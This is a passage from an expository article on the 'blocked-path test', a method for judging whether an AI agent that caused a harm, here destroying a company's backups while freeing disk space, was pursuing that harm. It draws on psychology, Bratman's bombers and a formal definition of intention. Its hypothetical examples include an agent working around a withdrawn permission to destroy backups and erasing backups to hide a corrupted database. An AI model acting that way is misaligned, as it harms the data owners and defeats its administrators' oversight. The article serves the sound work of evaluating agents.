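# Rerouting around a blocked harmful path as evidence that an AI agent pursues the harm

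## What is the blocked-path test?

The blocked-path test is an experiment for finding out whether an AI agent that caused a harm was pursuing that harm. An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task over many steps, running commands, reading the results and choosing what to do next. An agent can cause damage while working on its task, so the damage alone does not show whether the agent acted in order to cause it. The experimenter blocks the route that led to the harm, sets the same task again and watches whether the same harm comes about some other way. If it does, that is evidence that the agent was pursuing the harm, though the strength of the evidence depends on what else the agent could have done. Psychologists have used obstacles in a similar way for more than a century to identify goal-directed behaviour.

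### The backup example

An administrator tells an agent to free 200 GB on a server whose disk is nearly full. The agent lists the largest folders, finds one that holds old backups and deletes it. This frees the 200 GB but also destroys the only copies from which the company could have restored its older data.

Two explanations fit these facts. The agent may have deleted the backup folder because it needed space and the folder was large. Or it may have acted to get rid of the backups, and the request for space gave it an opportunity. Either way, the agent issues the same command and frees the same space on the disk, so the outcome doesn't distinguish the two explanations.

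The experimenter therefore sets up a copy of the server as it stood before the deletion, with the disk full and the backups in place, and takes away the agent's permission to delete that folder. The experimenter then gives the agent the original instruction again. The agent's remaining options fall into four kinds.

| Route still open | Frees space? | Destroys the backups? |
|---|---|---|
| Clearing temporary files | Yes | No |
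| Shortening the backup retention period | Yes | Yes |
| Damaging the backups where they lie | No | Yes |
| Doing nothing useful | No | No |

Temporary files are files that programs create while they work and no longer need, so deleting them harms nobody. The retention period is how many days the backup program keeps a copy before erasing it. If the agent shortens that period from a year to a week, the program's next clean-up erases every copy older than a week, which frees the space without the agent touching the folder. The agent could also damage the backups in place by overwriting each file with meaningless data of the same length, which makes the files worthless but frees no space. Doing nothing useful includes reporting failure, repeating the refused deletion, and wandering through folders until time runs out.

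Overwriting the files would be strange if the agent only wanted space. Clearing temporary files gives no sign of interest in the backups. Shortening the retention period is harder to interpret because an agent might do it either to free space or to get rid of the backups, and this ambiguity causes much of the test's difficulty.

### Pursued and incidental harm

The *harm* is the one outcome under test, and the experimenter describes it before the test begins. Here it is the loss of the backups, meaning that no copy remains from which anyone can restore the data. The description has to come first because the experimenter will check whether the *same* harm returns. An experimenter who described it only as "damage to the server" could count almost any later mishap, such as a crashed service or a missing log file, as the same harm.

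A *route* is a chain of actions and events by which the agent brings about an outcome. The chain can continue after the agent's last action. For example, when the agent shortens the retention period, the backup program erases backups, perhaps hours later. A route can also lead to more than one outcome, as when deleting the folder both freed space and destroyed the backups.

A *pursued harm* is a harm that the agent acts in order to bring about, either as an end or as a means to something else. If training had left an agent with a tendency to destroy backups wherever it found them, the agent would be pursuing the loss of the backups as an end. If an agent had corrupted a database and then erased the backups so that nobody could compare the old records with the new ones, it would be pursuing the loss as a means.

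An *incidental harm* results from the agent's action but plays no part in why it acts. In the example, deleting the folder is a means of freeing space even when the loss of the backups is incidental. The deletion makes room because it removes 200 GB from this disk, whether or not another copy exists. If the company had kept a second set of backups in another building, the deletion would have served the task equally well and nobody would have lost anything. The loss can be incidental even if the agent foresaw it, for example if it noted that the folder held backups and deleted it anyway. That is a serious fault in an agent with access to a company's server, but it is a different fault from pursuing the harm and needs a different fix.

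The test compares the agent with an *indifferent agent*, which neither seeks nor avoids the harm and chooses routes only by how well they serve its task. After the experimenter withdraws the permission, an indifferent agent weighs the temporary files against the retention setting by how much space each would free and how much effort each would take, without considering the backups. It can therefore cause the loss a second time because the harmful route was easier. A careful agent would leave the retention setting alone because changing it erases backups.

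*Rerouting* means reaching, or trying to reach, the same harm by another route after a block. An agent that tries to overwrite the backups after its deletion is refused has rerouted, even if it fails because the files are read-only. Repeating the refused deletion does not count, because that is the same route. Clearing the temporary files does not count either, because it is another way to free space that leaves the backups intact.

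The administrator needs different safeguards depending on whether the harm was incidental or pursued. The natural response to the original incident is to withdraw the permission, as the experimenter did. If the loss was incidental, that may well be enough. The next time the disk fills up, the agent will look for space elsewhere, and the backups will survive unless the easiest space to find happens to be theirs. If the agent was pursuing the loss, the administrator has closed only one of several routes to it. The folder stays in place for a while, so the fix appears to work, but then the backups disappear through the retention setting or turn out to be unreadable. To prevent the loss in that case, the administrator would have to change or remove the agent, or protect the backups against every route, for instance by keeping a copy on a machine the agent cannot reach.

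### Origins in psychology

In *The Principles of Psychology*, a textbook first published in 1890, William James (1918) used what happens at an obstacle as an outward sign to distinguish purposeful behaviour from mechanical motion. Iron filings fly to a magnet, but if a card covers its poles, they press against the card and stay there, even though they could reach the metal by going a short way round the edge. Romeo moves towards Juliet just as directly when nothing is between them, but if a wall is built, he climbs it or finds another way round. Similarly, air bubbles rising through a pail of water get stuck beneath the bottom of an upturned jar, while a frog that needs air explores the obstacle and swims back down until it can get out under the rim. The filings follow a fixed path, and whether they reach the magnet depends on accidents. With the lover, James wrote, "it is the end which is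 fixed, the path may be modified indefinitely".

He drew a general rule from these cases. Each change in the conditions around inorganic matter produces a different result, whereas an intelligent agent responds to such changes by acting differently and still reaches the same end. In the terms of the blocked-path test, the card and the wall are blocks, and Romeo's climb is a change of route.

James used Romeo to distinguish things that have a goal from things that have none, but the agent on the server already has at least one goal, the 200 GB that the administrator asked for. It will therefore look for a way around an obstacle whether or not it cares about the backups. If it loses access to the backup folder, for example, it may clear temporary files instead. Finding another route is thus weak evidence by itself that the agent pursues the harm. The experimenter has to check whether the new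 route leads back to the harm when the task alone would not have taken the agent there.

James was also wary of reading too much into behaviour that looks purposeful. Digestion and plant growth produce useful results, and he observed that most people attributed these to automatic mechanism. Experiments on headless frogs were harder to interpret. If an experimenter puts acid on such a frog's right knee, its right foot wipes the acid off. If the experimenter then cuts off that foot, the frog often uses the left one. Pflüger and Lewes, whom James cites, argued that a mere mechanism would keep moving the right stump in the air. They took the switch to the left foot as a sign that the frog had been moving for the sake of the result. James reported this argument without committing himself to it. In his next chapter, he noted that these frogs' wiping movements vary so little that they almost resemble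 those of a jumping-jack, a toy that twitches when someone pulls its string.

For James the dispute was about where mind is present. An experimenter testing an agent on a server doesn't have to settle that. Pursuit, as defined above, requires only that the loss of the backups help to explain which actions the agent selects, and that could be true of a system with no consciousness. But the frogs show that a change of means can come from something much simpler than a lover's planning. James also wrote that the frogs "often" switched feet, and some of them never tried the other foot.

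Later work with rats raised the question of what counts as a different means. D. A. Macfarlane, a student of the psychologist Edward Tolman, taught rats to swim through a maze to reach food, then put in a raised floor so that they had to wade. After one run to get used to it, the rats did as well as before, according to *Psychological Perspectives on Behavior*, a chapter of the book *The Things We Do*. Wading takes different movements from swimming, so the rats could not have learned the maze as a fixed sequence of strokes, but they still followed the same passages to the same box. Whether they took "another route" depends on how finely one describes a route, and the experimenter with the server has to decide this in advance. It seems sensible to count deleting the backup folder with a different program as the same route, and shortening the retention period as a new one, since the backups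 then disappear through a different chain of events.

In *The Psychology of Interpersonal Relations* (1958), the Austrian psychologist Fritz Heider made the contrast between fixed and varying ends part of a wider theory of how ordinary people explain what others do. He distinguished personal causality, in which a person brings something about intentionally, from impersonal causality, which covers everything else. Malle and Ickes (2000) point out in *Fritz Heider* that he counted effects that involve a person but no intention as impersonal, so the distinction is not between people and things. They complain that later psychologists widely misread him on this. An incidental harm is impersonal in Heider's sense. The agent deleted the folder deliberately, but it was not trying to destroy the backups.

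Heider's way of telling the two apart is close to James's. In the analysis that *The rediscovery of Fritz Heider’s early social cognition* (2025) takes from his book, an event without a person in it runs forward from its circumstances: circumstances *c*₁, *c*₂ and *c*₃ produce the different effects *e*₁, *e*₂ and *e*₃. When a person acts towards a goal, the circumstances still vary, but the person meets them with different means *m* and arrives at the same effect *e*. The goal selects the means. Psychologists call this pattern equifinality, and Biro, Csibra and Gergely (2007), in *The role of behavioural cues in understanding goal-directed actions in infancy*, credit Heider with it as a cue to goal-directed action. (The word has a looser use as well: a marble that someone drops anywhere into a round bowl ends up at the same lowest spot, which is the illustration in the article *Equifinality*,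 and the marble has no goal.)

Heider also distinguished what a person is trying to do from why they are trying to do it. The blocked-path test provides evidence about what an agent is trying to do. If its actions keep leading to the loss of the backups, whichever path is open, that is evidence that it is trying to cause the loss. The rerouting doesn't show whether the agent wants the backups gone for their own sake or to hide a corrupted database, because it looks the same in both cases.

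Even infants seem to use the cue. Biro and colleagues describe an experiment in which babies watched a small circle repeatedly jump over a rectangle to reach a large circle. The experimenters then removed the rectangle. Judging by how long they looked, infants of nine and twelve months were less surprised when the small circle now went straight across than when it kept jumping. They apparently took the large circle to be the goal and expected the small circle to stop detouring once the obstacle was gone. In another study, older infants attributed a goal to a wooden rod when it moved by itself and had a conspicuous effect, but the youngest, at about six months, did so only when the rod also reached its target in varying ways.

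These experiments show what observers infer when the means vary, but not that the observers are right, since the circle had no goal. In 1944 Heider and Marianne Simmel had shown adults a film of moving geometric shapes, and nearly all of the viewers described the shapes as characters who loved, fought and bullied one another. Malle and Ickes defend the viewers because Heider had planned the film as a story about two lovers and a bully, and the audience understood what he meant. Still, a person who watches an agent return to the backups by a new route will very easily see it as pursuing a goal. This is a reason to compare the agent with an indifferent one facing the same open routes, rather than rely on the impression its behaviour makes.

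### What the experimenter has to settle

The experimenter must choose whether to block the action or only the harm. Withdrawing the permission is an action block, which prevents the harm but also stops the agent from freeing the 200 GB. A harm block would let the deletion free the space without losing the backups.

How much the test shows depends on how many other routes stay open, and of which kinds. If changing the retention setting is the only remaining way to free 200 GB, an agent that is indifferent to the harm will change it, and the test will wrongly suggest that the agent pursues the harm. If the server also holds a dozen caches that the agent could clear with less effort, the needs of the task make it much harder to explain why the agent changed the setting.

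If the agent reroutes, it has targeted the backups again, but only on one copy of one server and under one instruction. The experimenter must then decide how much this should raise the suspicion that the agent was targeting them the first time, and whether it helps predict what the agent would do on a different machine.

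## Why should an agent that pursues a harm reroute when an indifferent one would not?

Rerouting is evidence that an agent pursues a harm because, when one path is blocked, an agent that pursues the harm and one that is indifferent to it tend to choose differently among the remaining routes.

1. An agent that pursues a harm will take another route to it if such a route is open, the agent knows about it, and the result is worth the effort to the agent.
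2. An indifferent agent will cause the harm again only at the *chance rate*, which is how often its task alone would lead it there, given the open routes and what each of them costs.
3. This agent caused the harm again more often than that.
4. It is therefore more probable than before that this agent pursues the harm.

### An argument from likelihoods

An agent that pursues the loss of the backups will find another way to destroy them, but finding another way does not prove that the agent pursues the loss. Inferring "A" from "if A, then B" and "B" is the fallacy of affirming the consequent, since B can have other causes. On the server, for example, a shortage of temporary files can lead even an indifferent agent to shorten the retention period.

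The longer argument avoids the mistake because it compares how probable the rerouting is under each explanation. Let E stand for the observation that the agent rerouted. Bayes' rule then gives:

P(pursued | E) / P(incidental | E) = P(pursued) / P(incidental) × P(E | pursued) / P(E | incidental)

The left side is the odds that the agent pursued the harm, given the test result. The first fraction on the right is the odds before the test, which depend on what the experimenter already knows about the agent, such as how its developers trained it. The last fraction is the *likelihood ratio*, the probability of rerouting if the agent pursues the harm divided by the probability of rerouting if the harm is incidental. A ratio above 1 raises the odds of pursuit, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged.

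The first premise gives a reason to expect that a pursuing agent will usually reroute. The strength of the evidence depends on how many times more likely it is to do so than an indifferent agent, which would reroute only by chance. This doesn't require that a pursuing agent always reroutes or that an indifferent one never does. A pursuing agent might give up half the time, and rerouting would still be evidence of pursuit if an indifferent agent hardly ever rerouted. But if pursuit was very improbable to begin with, it may remain improbable even after a clear case of rerouting.

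*Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a thesis on autonomous systems, also grades the evidence for intention rather than giving a yes or no. It first measures the agent's influence over an outcome, which is the difference in the outcome's probability between the best attempt to achieve it and the best attempt to avoid it. An "intention quotient" between 0 and 1 then measures how close the agent's behaviour comes to either extreme. An agent that destroyed the backups in nearly every run would score close to 1, but so would an indifferent agent if changing the retention setting were the easiest way to free space. The quotient by itself compares an agent with the most and least harmful behaviour possible, whereas the blocked-path test requires a comparison with an agent that is only doing its task.

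### The premises on the server

Whether the premises hold depends on how much effort each route takes and what the agent gains from it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that having 200 GB free is worth 10 points to any agent with this task. Deleting the backup folder takes 1 point of effort and overwriting the backups takes 2. Clearing the temporary files takes 3, because they are scattered over many folders, and shortening the retention period takes 4, because the agent has to find and edit the backup program's settings. An agent that pursues the loss of the backups values that loss at 5 points, and an indifferent agent values it at 0.

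When every route is open, both agents delete the folder. This earns the indifferent agent 10 − 1 = 9 points and the pursuing agent 10 + 5 − 1 = 14, the most each can earn.

Then the experimenter withdraws the permission to delete the folder. The indifferent agent would get 7 points from clearing the temporary files and 6 from shortening the retention period, so it clears the files. The pursuing agent would also get 7 from clearing the files, but it would get 11 from shortening the retention period because that also destroys the backups. Clearing the files and then overwriting the backups would give it 10, so it shortens the retention period.

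The pursuing agent reroutes here only because a worthwhile route remains. If the backups were read-only, and a password on the settings raised the effort of editing them from 4 points to 12, shortening the retention period would bring it only 3 points. It would then clear the temporary files, as the indifferent agent does, although it values the loss as much as before. It would do the same if it had never learned that the backup program has a retention setting. An experimenter who sees the backups survive therefore needs a *capability check*, a separate trial that directly asks the agent to use the alternative route. If the agent can't do it when asked, its failure to reroute is weak evidence of what it was pursuing.

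The second premise is more useful when the harmless routes are easier. Suppose there are so few temporary files that clearing enough of them takes 5 points of effort. The indifferent agent now gets 5 points from clearing them and 6 from shortening the retention period, so it destroys the backups again. Both agents behave identically, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the experimenter learns nothing. Real agents also vary from run to run, because a language model usually picks its words partly at random. An indifferent agent might occasionally shorten the retention period even when clearing files is a little easier. The chance rate is therefore normally between 0 and 1, and it rises as the harmful route becomes easier.

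A single test can't establish the third premise, because an indifferent agent would also change the retention period now and then. To show that an agent takes the harmful route more often than that, the experimenter has to repeat the test and estimate the chance rate. The experimenter should also exclude losses that the agent had no part in. If the backup program was going to erase the old copies that night whatever the agent did, their disappearance isn't evidence about the agent.

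### Bratman's two bombers

In this calculation, the pursuing agent tries again because it values the loss just as much after its first attempt fails. Michael Bratman gave a reason to expect this in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), where he treated intentions as parts of plans. He compared two pilots who both hope to weaken an enemy by dropping bombs. Terror Bomber plans to bomb a school because the children's deaths will terrorise the population. Strategic Bomber plans to bomb a munitions plant. He knows the bombs will also kill the children in the school next to it, and after much worry he has decided that destroying the plant outweighs their deaths.

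Both pilots expect the children to die, but the deaths are a means to victory for Terror Bomber and a side effect for Strategic Bomber. An agent that knowingly deletes the backups only to free up space is in Strategic Bomber's position.

Philosophers mostly use the two pilots to discuss the doctrine of double effect, which holds that causing a harm as a foreseen side effect is sometimes permissible when causing it as a means would be wrong. Bratman was interested in the psychology rather than the moral principle, as he says in the passage reproduced in Information Philosopher's *Double Effect*. The blocked-path test doesn't depend on the doctrine either, because an administrator who considers both kinds of agent equally blameworthy may still need to know which kind is running on the server.

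Bratman distinguished the pilots by three roles that an intention plays. Ezio Di Nucci's *Double Effect and Terror Bombing* sets these out with quotations from Bratman's book. First, an agent that intends a result has to work out how to bring it about. Terror Bomber has to work out what time of day to attack and what sort of bomb will kill the children, while Strategic Bomber does not. Similarly, an agent pursuing the loss of the backups would have to find out whether other copies exist, since one surviving copy would defeat its purpose.

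The second role is to rule out conflicting plans. Terror Bomber will not order a troop movement that would lead the enemy to evacuate the school, even if the movement would be useful. *Two Faces of Intention* (Bratman, 1984) explains why intentions rule out conflicting plans and desires do not. People use intentions to coordinate what they do over time, so it should be possible to carry them all out together. Someone can want both to play basketball and to finish a paper today, knowing that there is time for only one, but it would be irrational to intend both. On the server, an agent pursuing the loss would not copy the backups to another machine before deleting the folder. An indifferent agent would have no reason to avoid making the copy except the effort.

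The third role is to guide what the agent does as circumstances change. If Terror Bomber hears during the flight that the children are now in another school, he will try to bomb that school instead, while Strategic Bomber will fly on to the plant. The blocked-path test checks for this role. Withdrawing the permission is like moving the children, and the experimenter watches whether the agent looks for another way to reach the backups or just carries on freeing space.

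The legal philosopher Antony Duff proposed a related test, which *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) applies to machine-learning systems. Under this test, an agent intends the effects without which it would consider its action a failure. If the 200 GB is free and the backups survive, an indifferent agent has succeeded, but an agent that was trying to delete the backups has failed and so has a reason to try again.

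Peet (2023), in *Contrastive Intentions*, gives a case in which the harm has none of the three roles. A billionaire offers Ben $3,000,000 to fill a house with poisonous gas. Ben starts pumping, discovers that a family is inside, and reluctantly carries on. He doesn't look for the surest way to kill them, he needn't avoid plans that would let them live, and he would keep pumping without killing them if he could. Unlike an indifferent agent, he would rather the family lived.

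### Where Bratman's account needs care

Bratman was describing people who plan, and an AI agent may not plan as fully as they do. *Intention is choice with commitment* (Cohen and Levesque, 1990) turned his three roles into a formal theory, meant partly as a specification for artificial agents. A central part of the theory is the set of conditions under which an agent may drop a goal. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) repeats the theory's requirement that an agent that intends an outcome believes the outcome is possible. An agent can therefore stop trying to reach the backups because it concludes, rightly or wrongly, that they are now out of reach, even if it was never indifferent to them.

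Some systems may be unable to reroute. A model-free reinforcement-learning agent learns from reward which action to take in each situation, without learning to predict the results of its actions. If training had rewarded such an agent for deleting backup folders, it would delete them reliably, and arguably it would be pursuing their loss. But if the deletion failed, it would have no model from which to work out that changing a retention setting would also remove the backups. Language-model agents can often work out a new route, so the first premise is more plausible for them, but it is still an assumption about the particular agent.

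It can also be hard to say exactly what the agent intends. Di Nucci illustrates this with a well-known thought experiment in which a bystander can stop a runaway trolley from killing five people only by pushing a heavy man off a bridge into its path. The bystander has to consider whether the man is heavy enough, but not how to make sure the trolley kills him, and the bystander would not push if the trolley stopped by itself. By Bratman's three roles, then, the bystander intends to stop the trolley and merely foresees the death. Many who distinguish intending from foreseeing would reject that result. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness, because the death is so close to the means that it seems odd to separate them.

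In the server example, an agent might be trying to remove the backup folder, perhaps to tidy the directory, with the data loss only a side effect. If every open route removes both the folder and the data, rerouting can't show which one the agent is trying to remove. The experimenter can find out by leaving open one route that removes the folder but keeps the data, such as moving the folder to another disk, and another that destroys the data but keeps the folder, such as overwriting the files. The agent will move the folder if it is tidying up and overwrite the files if it is pursuing the data loss.

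Bratman also noted that the two pilots face different options, and that Strategic Bomber might be just as willing to bomb the school if that were the only way to weaken the enemy. A badly designed test could create the same situation. Suppose the server keeps 200 GB in reserve for restoring backups and releases it when there are no backups left to restore. If the experimenter blocks every other way of freeing space, an agent that had no interest in the backups may destroy them as a means of getting the 200 GB. It would then be pursuing the loss in the second run, even though the loss was incidental in the first. The experimenter can avoid this by leaving plenty of temporary files on the disk, so that the agent can finish its task without using the harm as a means.

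Jonathan Bennett, who discussed the two kinds of bombing before Bratman did, eventually stopped trying to define an intended means by what an agent would do in altered circumstances. But according to *Aiming and Intending* (Bumpus 2000), he still saw the question of what the agent would do as the best hope of telling the two pilots apart. Rerouting has roughly the same role in the argument from likelihoods, as a sign that the agent pursues the harm rather than what pursuing it consists in.

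### A formal definition of intention

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intention for AI systems and proves that, under strict conditions, an observer can establish it from behaviour alone. Informally, an agent intended to cause an outcome with its action if another action would have been just as good for it, had that action been guaranteed to cause the outcome too. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. If something else were certain to destroy the car, Bob would still want to start the fire, so he did not intend to destroy the car. If the insurance money were certain to arrive anyway, he would leave the garage standing, so he did intend to get the money. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) turns the definition into the practical question of whether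 the agent would have chosen differently if the outcome were going to occur regardless.

The formal version uses a *structural causal influence model*. This is a diagram of decisions, chance events and utilities, which measure how well things go for the agent, joined by arrows that show what influences what. The model also includes a function for each variable except the decision, and a probability distribution over the background circumstances. On the server, the agent decides which route to take, and that decision influences whether 200 GB becomes free and whether the backups are lost. For both kinds of agent, an arrow runs from the free space to the agent's utility, but only the pursuing agent also has an arrow from the loss of the backups to its utility.

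Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if a path runs from its decision through that outcome to its utility. The indifferent agent has no such path through the loss of the backups, so by their definition it can't intend it, even if it clearly foresees the loss.

A *policy*, written π, is a rule for what the agent does in each situation. Ward and colleagues compare the agent's actual policy π with an alternative policy π̂ that it could have followed. The agent subjectively intends a set of outcomes Y if, according to its own picture of the world,

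expected utility of π ≤ expected utility of π̂ when Y is fixed at the values it takes under π,

and no smaller set of outcomes would do. If fixing Y removes the advantage of π, then bringing about Y was the agent's reason for preferring π.

Y must be as small as possible, which excludes side effects. Ward and colleagues describe Alice, who gives to charity to help people, to impress her friends and to reduce her tax, and who would keep her money if she got only one of these benefits. Her donation also signs her up for a newsletter. If she were guaranteed all three benefits anyway, she would keep her money. Guaranteeing the newsletter too would change nothing, so she did not intend to receive it.

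An experimenter usually can't inspect an agent's picture of the world, so Ward and colleagues introduce a *policy oracle*, Γ, which maps each intervention on the environment to the policy the agent would follow after it. In the original environment M, the agent follows Γ(M). The agent *behaviourally intends* an outcome if that outcome belongs to a minimal set Y for which Γ(M) differs from Γ(M with Y fixed). This means that guaranteeing every outcome in Y changes the agent's behaviour, but guaranteeing only some of them does not.

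Their equivalence theorem states that behavioural and subjective intention coincide if the agent meets two conditions. It must be *robustly optimal*, meaning that its policy maximises expected utility under every intervention, and it must choose π over π̂ only when π brings strictly higher utility.

Fixing outcomes at the values they take under π doesn't change the value of π, because π would have produced those outcomes anyway. Suppose the agent did not subjectively intend these outcomes but switches to π̂ once they are fixed. Since it did not intend them, π is still strictly better than π̂ after the fixing, so switching loses utility. The agent is therefore not optimal, which contradicts the first condition.

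For the other direction, suppose the agent did intend the outcomes. Some π̂ is then at least as good as π once those outcomes are fixed. If π̂ is better, an optimal agent observably switches to it. If the two are equally good, optimality alone doesn't determine which one the agent chooses, so the theorem needs the second condition. Suppose clearing the temporary files took only 1 point of effort, the same as deleting the folder. The pursuing agent would delete the folder only for the extra 5 points it gets from the loss. If the loss were certain, both routes would be worth 14 points, and an agent that kept deleting the folder out of habit would not reveal its reason through its behaviour. An agent that needs a strict advantage to choose deletion would switch to the temporary files.

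No real agent on a server is robustly optimal, so its behaviour can change for reasons other than pursuing the harm. For example, a simple clean-up script might delete the largest folder but skip any folder marked as corrupt. If the backups are the largest folder and the experimenter guarantees their loss by corrupting them in advance, the script deletes something else. By the behavioural definition, it intended the loss of the backups, though nothing in the script depends on whether anyone can restore them. Ward and colleagues apply the definition to GPT-4 and to a game-playing agent, but they acknowledge that it fits a system better the more closely the system resembles a rational agent, and that it is unclear how closely language models do.

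The observer's model of the world also has to match the agent's. In an example from Ward and colleagues, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him when he nervously loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who happens to be his uncle. Louis has caused the death he wanted, but he did not intend to cause it that way. Similarly, an agent might shorten the retention period without realising that the backup program will then erase old copies. Even if it had deliberately targeted the backups in the first run, losing them the second time would be an accident.

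### Guaranteeing the harm and blocking it

Ward and colleagues guarantee an outcome and check whether the agent stops working towards it, while the blocked-path test obstructs the outcome and checks whether the agent tries again. Both tests concern how the agent tracks and responds to success or failure. In Bratman's 1984 paper, for example, a player steers a missile in a video game, and seeing it hit the target ends the attempt.

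We can use the invented numbers above to work out what each agent would do under both kinds of intervention. The experimenter guarantees the loss by overwriting the backups with meaningless data before the agent starts and making sure the agent can see this. The overwritten files still take up 200 GB. To guarantee the space, the experimenter arranges for the server to get a larger disk whatever the agent does, and words the instruction as a request for free space, so the agent has no order to delete anything.

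| What the experimenter does | Indifferent agent | Agent pursuing the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Changes nothing | Deletes the folder | Deletes the folder |
| Blocks the deletion | Clears temporary files | Shortens the retention period |
| Guarantees the loss | Deletes the folder | Deletes the folder |
| Guarantees the space | Does nothing | Deletes the folder |
| Guarantees both | Does nothing | Does nothing |

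Guaranteeing that the backups will be lost anyway does not distinguish the two agents here. The pursuing agent no longer needs to destroy the backups, but it still needs space, and deleting the folder is still the easiest way to get it. An experimenter who ran only this test would wrongly conclude that the loss was incidental for that agent.

Ward and colleagues' full definition gives the right answer because it also covers sets of outcomes. The pursuing agent still deletes the folder if only the loss or only the space is guaranteed, but stops if both are. The smallest set of guaranteed outcomes that changes its behaviour contains both, so it intended both. The indifferent agent stops once the space is guaranteed, so it intended only the space.

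Blocking the harmful path leads to the same conclusions as Ward and colleagues' definition more directly, but the experimenter has to read the result differently. Under their definition, any change of policy counts as evidence that the agent pursues the harm. After a block, even an indifferent agent has to find another way to free space, so only a change that again leads to the loss of the backups counts.

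The two methods agree in this example because the block leaves the pursuing agent another route to the harm that it knows and finds worth the effort, and leaves the indifferent agent an easier, harmless one. If either route is missing, the methods can give different results. When the read-only files and the password make the backups too hard to reach, the pursuing agent clears temporary files, as the indifferent one does, so the block doesn't distinguish them. The guarantees still distinguish them because they don't require a second route to the harm. When temporary files are scarce, both agents shorten the retention period after a block, but only the pursuing agent still deletes the folder when the space is certain to arrive.

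Guarantees are therefore more reliable in principle, but they work only if the agent believes that the backups are already worthless, or that the disk is coming. The news may also affect more than that one outcome. In one demonstration, Ward and colleagues told GPT-4 that an outcome had already come about, and they could not say whether its answer changed because of its intentions or because it now understood the request differently. A block can also convey something unintended, since the agent may take a refused command as a sign that the administrator wants the folder kept. But a block doesn't require the experimenter to persuade the agent that the harm has already happened, and administrators withdraw permissions after incidents anyway.

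## Which link should the experimenter block?

An experimenter can block the path to a harm at several points, and the choice of point determines what rerouting is evidence of. Blocking the action itself also removes its benefit to the task, so even an agent indifferent to the harm needs another way to do the task, and that way may happen to cause the same harm. If the experimenter lets the action succeed and blocks only the harm, an indifferent agent still gets the benefit and has no task-related reason to take further steps towards the harm.

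### Two causal structures

If the loss of the backups is incidental, deleting the folder has two separate effects:

deletion → 200 GB free

deletion → backups lost

The agent acts for the sake of the free space, and nothing it wants depends on the loss. If the agent is instead erasing the backups to hide a corrupted database, the loss is a step towards what it wants:

deletion → backups lost → corruption stays hidden

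If the agent pursues the loss as an end, the chain stops at the loss. In all these cases, the deletion also frees 200 GB.

An action block prevents the deletion and everything that would have followed from it. A harm block prevents only the loss that the deletion would have caused, so the deletion still frees the space. The agent is therefore worse off under a harm block only if it was pursuing the loss.

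The same distinction applies to an example from Ward and colleagues, in which Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. Hiding Bob's matches would be an action block. He would look for another way to start the fire, and that fire might destroy the car too. Parking the car on another street would be a harm block. Bob would burn down the garage as planned and would have no reason to look for the car.

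An agent that pursues a harm as a means may also switch to a different means. If the agent with the corrupted database can't get rid of the backups, it might forge the report that compares the old records with the new ones. The backups then survive, even though the agent was trying to get rid of them in the first run. An experimenter who suspects a particular further aim should therefore check for other ways of achieving it, and either block them or record when the agent uses them.

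### Forbidding the deletion

In the earlier calculation, the indifferent agent cleared the temporary files after this action block when that took 3 points of effort, but destroyed the backups again when clearing them took 5.

The experimenter can lower the chance rate by adding harmless files that are easy to clear, but has to know which ones the agent would find easy.

Action blocks are still simple to set up. Administrators use the same fix after real incidents, so the test shows directly whether that fix would keep the backups safe.

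### Allowing the deletion but saving the backups

In a harm block, the experimenter lets the agent delete the folder but keeps a copy of the backups on a second disk, and the agent knows about the copy. Deleting the folder still frees 200 GB but no longer causes the harm, because the copy survives.

An indifferent agent deletes the folder, finds that it has the space and stops. An agent pursuing the loss still has to delete the copy. As before, the free space is worth 10 points to either agent, and the loss is worth another 5 to the pursuing one. Suppose that deleting the folder takes 1 point of effort and deleting the copy takes another 2. Either agent gets 10 − 1 = 9 points if it stops after deleting the folder. If it also deletes the copy, the indifferent agent gets 10 − 1 − 2 = 7 points and the pursuing agent gets 10 + 5 − 1 − 2 = 12.

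| What the experimenter does | Effort of clearing temporary files | Indifferent agent | Agent pursuing the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbids the deletion | 3 points | Clears temporary files | Shortens the retention period |
| Forbids the deletion | 5 points | Shortens the retention period | Shortens the retention period |
| Allows the deletion, keeps a copy | 3 or 5 points | Deletes the folder | Deletes the folder and the copy |

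The harm block distinguishes the agents even when temporary files are scarce, because neither agent needs them.

In this version of the test, even a careful agent might delete the folder, since a copy of the data is safe elsewhere. The deletion is therefore not evidence that the agent is pursuing the harm. Only actions that target the copy count as rerouting.

Deleting the copy has to be useless for the task, so the copy belongs on a second disk. If it were on the full disk, an indifferent agent might delete it to free more space. The agent also has to be able to reach the copy without too much effort. If the effort of deleting it took away 6 points, the pursuing agent would get 8 points for deleting both and 9 for stopping, so it would stop. The experimenter can fill both places with made-up data so that nobody loses anything if the agent succeeds.

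How the agent learns about the copy matters too. In the demonstration that Ward and colleagues found hard to interpret, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused once the user claimed to know already how to make it. The added claim also named the explosive in plain English, which may have prompted the refusal. Similarly, an instruction that begins by explaining where the backups are could make an agent think about backups rather than only about space. The experimenter could draw less attention to the copy by letting the agent learn of it from the output of its own command. After the deletion, the server could report that 200 GB are free and that the second disk holds a copy of the deleted files. The experimenter then sees whether the agent carries on after its task is complete.

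A harm block isn't always possible. If the server holds its free space in reserve until no backups exist anywhere, as in the earlier example, the task's benefit comes through the harm:

deletion → backups lost → reserve released

Keeping a copy would also keep the reserve locked, so the agent would lose the benefit as well.

### Blocking one route or a segment that several share

An action block can close a single route or a stretch that several routes share. In 1930 the psychologists Edward Tolman and C. H. Honzik used this difference to test whether rats could work out which detours were still open. Their maze had three paths to the food, numbered from shortest to longest. Paths 1 and 2 shared their final stretch, which Path 3 bypassed. Block A closed Path 1 before Path 2 rejoined it, leaving both detours open. Block B closed the shared stretch, leaving only Path 3.

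In *Spatial Learning and Action Planning in a Prefrontal Cortical Network Model*, Martinet, Sheynikhovich and colleagues (2011) trained simulated rats on a schedule modelled on the original one. On the first day, each rat made one forced run through each path and then nine free runs. On each of the next 13 days, it made ten runs with Block A in place and two with no block, which kept up its preference for Path 1. On day 15, after meeting Block A 130 times, it made seven runs with Block B.

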